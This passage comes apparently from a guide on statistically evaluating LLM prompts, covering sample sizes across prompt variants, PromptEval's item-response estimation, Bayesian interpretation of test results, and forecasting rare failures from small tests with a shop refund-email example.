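where *σ*² is the variance of the scores between versions and *ε* is the margin. Lior and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks and found variances from almost zero to 0.0051. With a margin of one point, a variance of 0.0003 requires about 8 versions and a variance of 0.0051 requires about 138. Their procedure could never return 138, because it treats the average of 100 versions as exact. With a margin of five points, though, six versions would be enough even in the worst case. If the budget is too small, they advise accepting a wider margin or lower confidence.

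### Estimating many versions from a few tests

A developer can also avoid running every version on every input. PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who have answered different questions. In its simplest form, it assumes that version *i* of a prompt gets item *j* right with probability

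1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ_i* − *β_j*)))

where *θ_i* is the quality of the version and *β_j* is the difficulty of the item.

Twenty versions of the refund prompt and 200 emails make 4,000 combinations. The developer could run 400 of them, with each version tested on 20 emails and each email tested with two versions. A program then estimates every *θ* and *β* from the results, predicts the results of the other 3,600, and calculates a score for each version. Without the difficulty estimates, a version that happened to get 20 easy emails would look better than it is.

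On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the method accurately estimated how scores were distributed across 100 versions of a prompt, using about as many tests as running two versions in full. Estimates of the middle of the distribution were good even with few tests, but estimates for the best and worst versions usually needed more. The developer has to supply the versions, and the method can't estimate how a wording outside that set would score.

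The formula assumes that a better version is better on every item, which is a more serious limitation for anyone looking for brittleness. In the Wharton study, "Please" helped with some questions and hurt with others. Maia Polo and colleagues also added information about the wording of each version, but that still gave each version a single quality for all items. The method can therefore estimate an average from few test runs, but it isn't designed to find the particular email that a new wording makes the model get wrong.

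### How far a result should change the developer's mind

The chance that a prompt still has a serious hidden assumption after passing a test depends on how likely one was before the test and how good the test is at finding it. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose that 30% of prompts like this one have a serious hidden assumption. The test fails 60% of the prompts that have one (detection) and 10% of those that don't (false alarms). For 100 such prompts:

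| | Test fails | Test passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious hidden assumption | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| None | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Of the 75 prompts that pass, 12 have a hidden assumption, so a pass lowers the probability from 30% to 16%. Of the 25 that fail, 18 have one, so a failure raises it to 72%. In the form of Bayes' rule, the calculation for a pass is

P(hidden | pass) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.16

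In this example a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, but that isn't true of every test. If grading mistakes made half of the sound prompts fail, a failure would raise the probability only to 34%, and the developer would learn little from it.

A second pass lowers the probability again, to about 8%, if the second test is equally good and could find an assumption that the first one missed. If the second test would miss the same assumptions, as when the developer only adds more paraphrases, the probability stays close to 16%.

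The detection rate is the hardest number to know. A mutation score gives some idea of it, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. The rate also depends on which hidden assumption the test is meant to catch. For example, if a rewording test fails 10% of prompts whether or not they leave out the currency, a pass doesn't change the probability that a prompt leaves it out.

### What more tests can't fix

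The 3/*n* bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. If the developer tests 300 emails from the spring and the shop starts selling in France in the summer, the bound doesn't cover the French emails. Even a representative sample gives only a loose bound for small groups. If 5% of customers pay in euros, a random 300 emails will include about 15 from them, and even if all 15 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is 18% (the 3/*n* shortcut gives 20%, but it is less accurate for small samples). To lower that bound, the developer has to collect more emails from customers who pay in euros.

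A requirement missing from the grader is a worse problem. If the grader checks only the number, even a million tests won't reveal the missing currency. The bound on the failure rate will shrink towards zero, but it covers only wrong numbers, and a refund can be wrong in other ways.

To show that a prompt fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. The grader would also have to be almost perfect. If the prompt fails on one email in 10,000 and the grader wrongly rejects one good output in 1,000, the grader will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure.

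In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from much smaller tests. They mainly studied whether people could get Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous substances. Counting passes and failures wastes information, because if each input is run only once, one that fails once in 200 runs looks the same as one that never fails. So they estimated each input's *elicitation probability*, the share of its outputs that show the unwanted behaviour.

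A large number of small probabilities can add up to a serious risk. If *n* inputs have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p_n*, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p_n*)

With 10,000 emails that each fail once in 10,000 runs, this comes to 63%, although none of the emails would look suspicious in testing.

To forecast how risky the riskiest inputs in a larger set will be, the researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from, say, the riskiest of 100,000 inputs.

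In the tests on dangerous substances, the forecast for the riskiest input was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the inputs was too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, because if the forecast for the worst email is 1%, the true probability could easily be 0.1% or 10%.

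For most of these forecasts, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful output directly from the model. This is often impossible with a commercial model. Omar and colleagues couldn't obtain the probability of a whole answer from any of the three they tested. The alternative is to run every input many times, as Jones and colleagues did with 10,000 inputs on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took 100 outputs for each input, or 500 where too few inputs had produced a failure. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst input would fail more than half the time. Running even 1,000 of the shop's emails 100 times each would take 100,000 runs.

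The method also doesn't work if every run of every email passes, because all the estimated probabilities are then zero and there is no line to extend. Because it uses only the ten highest scores, a different sample of emails could give a noticeably different forecast. The researchers tested it on sets up to 1,000 times as large as the original sample, but a popular application may handle far more inputs than that. They assumed that later inputs would come from the same source as the test inputs, so the method can't predict what will happen when the French emails arrive.

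They suggest applying it to a system already in use. This would partly solve that last problem because the inputs would be real and up to date. The shop could take a random sample of each week's emails, run each one many times without paying anything out, and look for emails whose results have started to vary.
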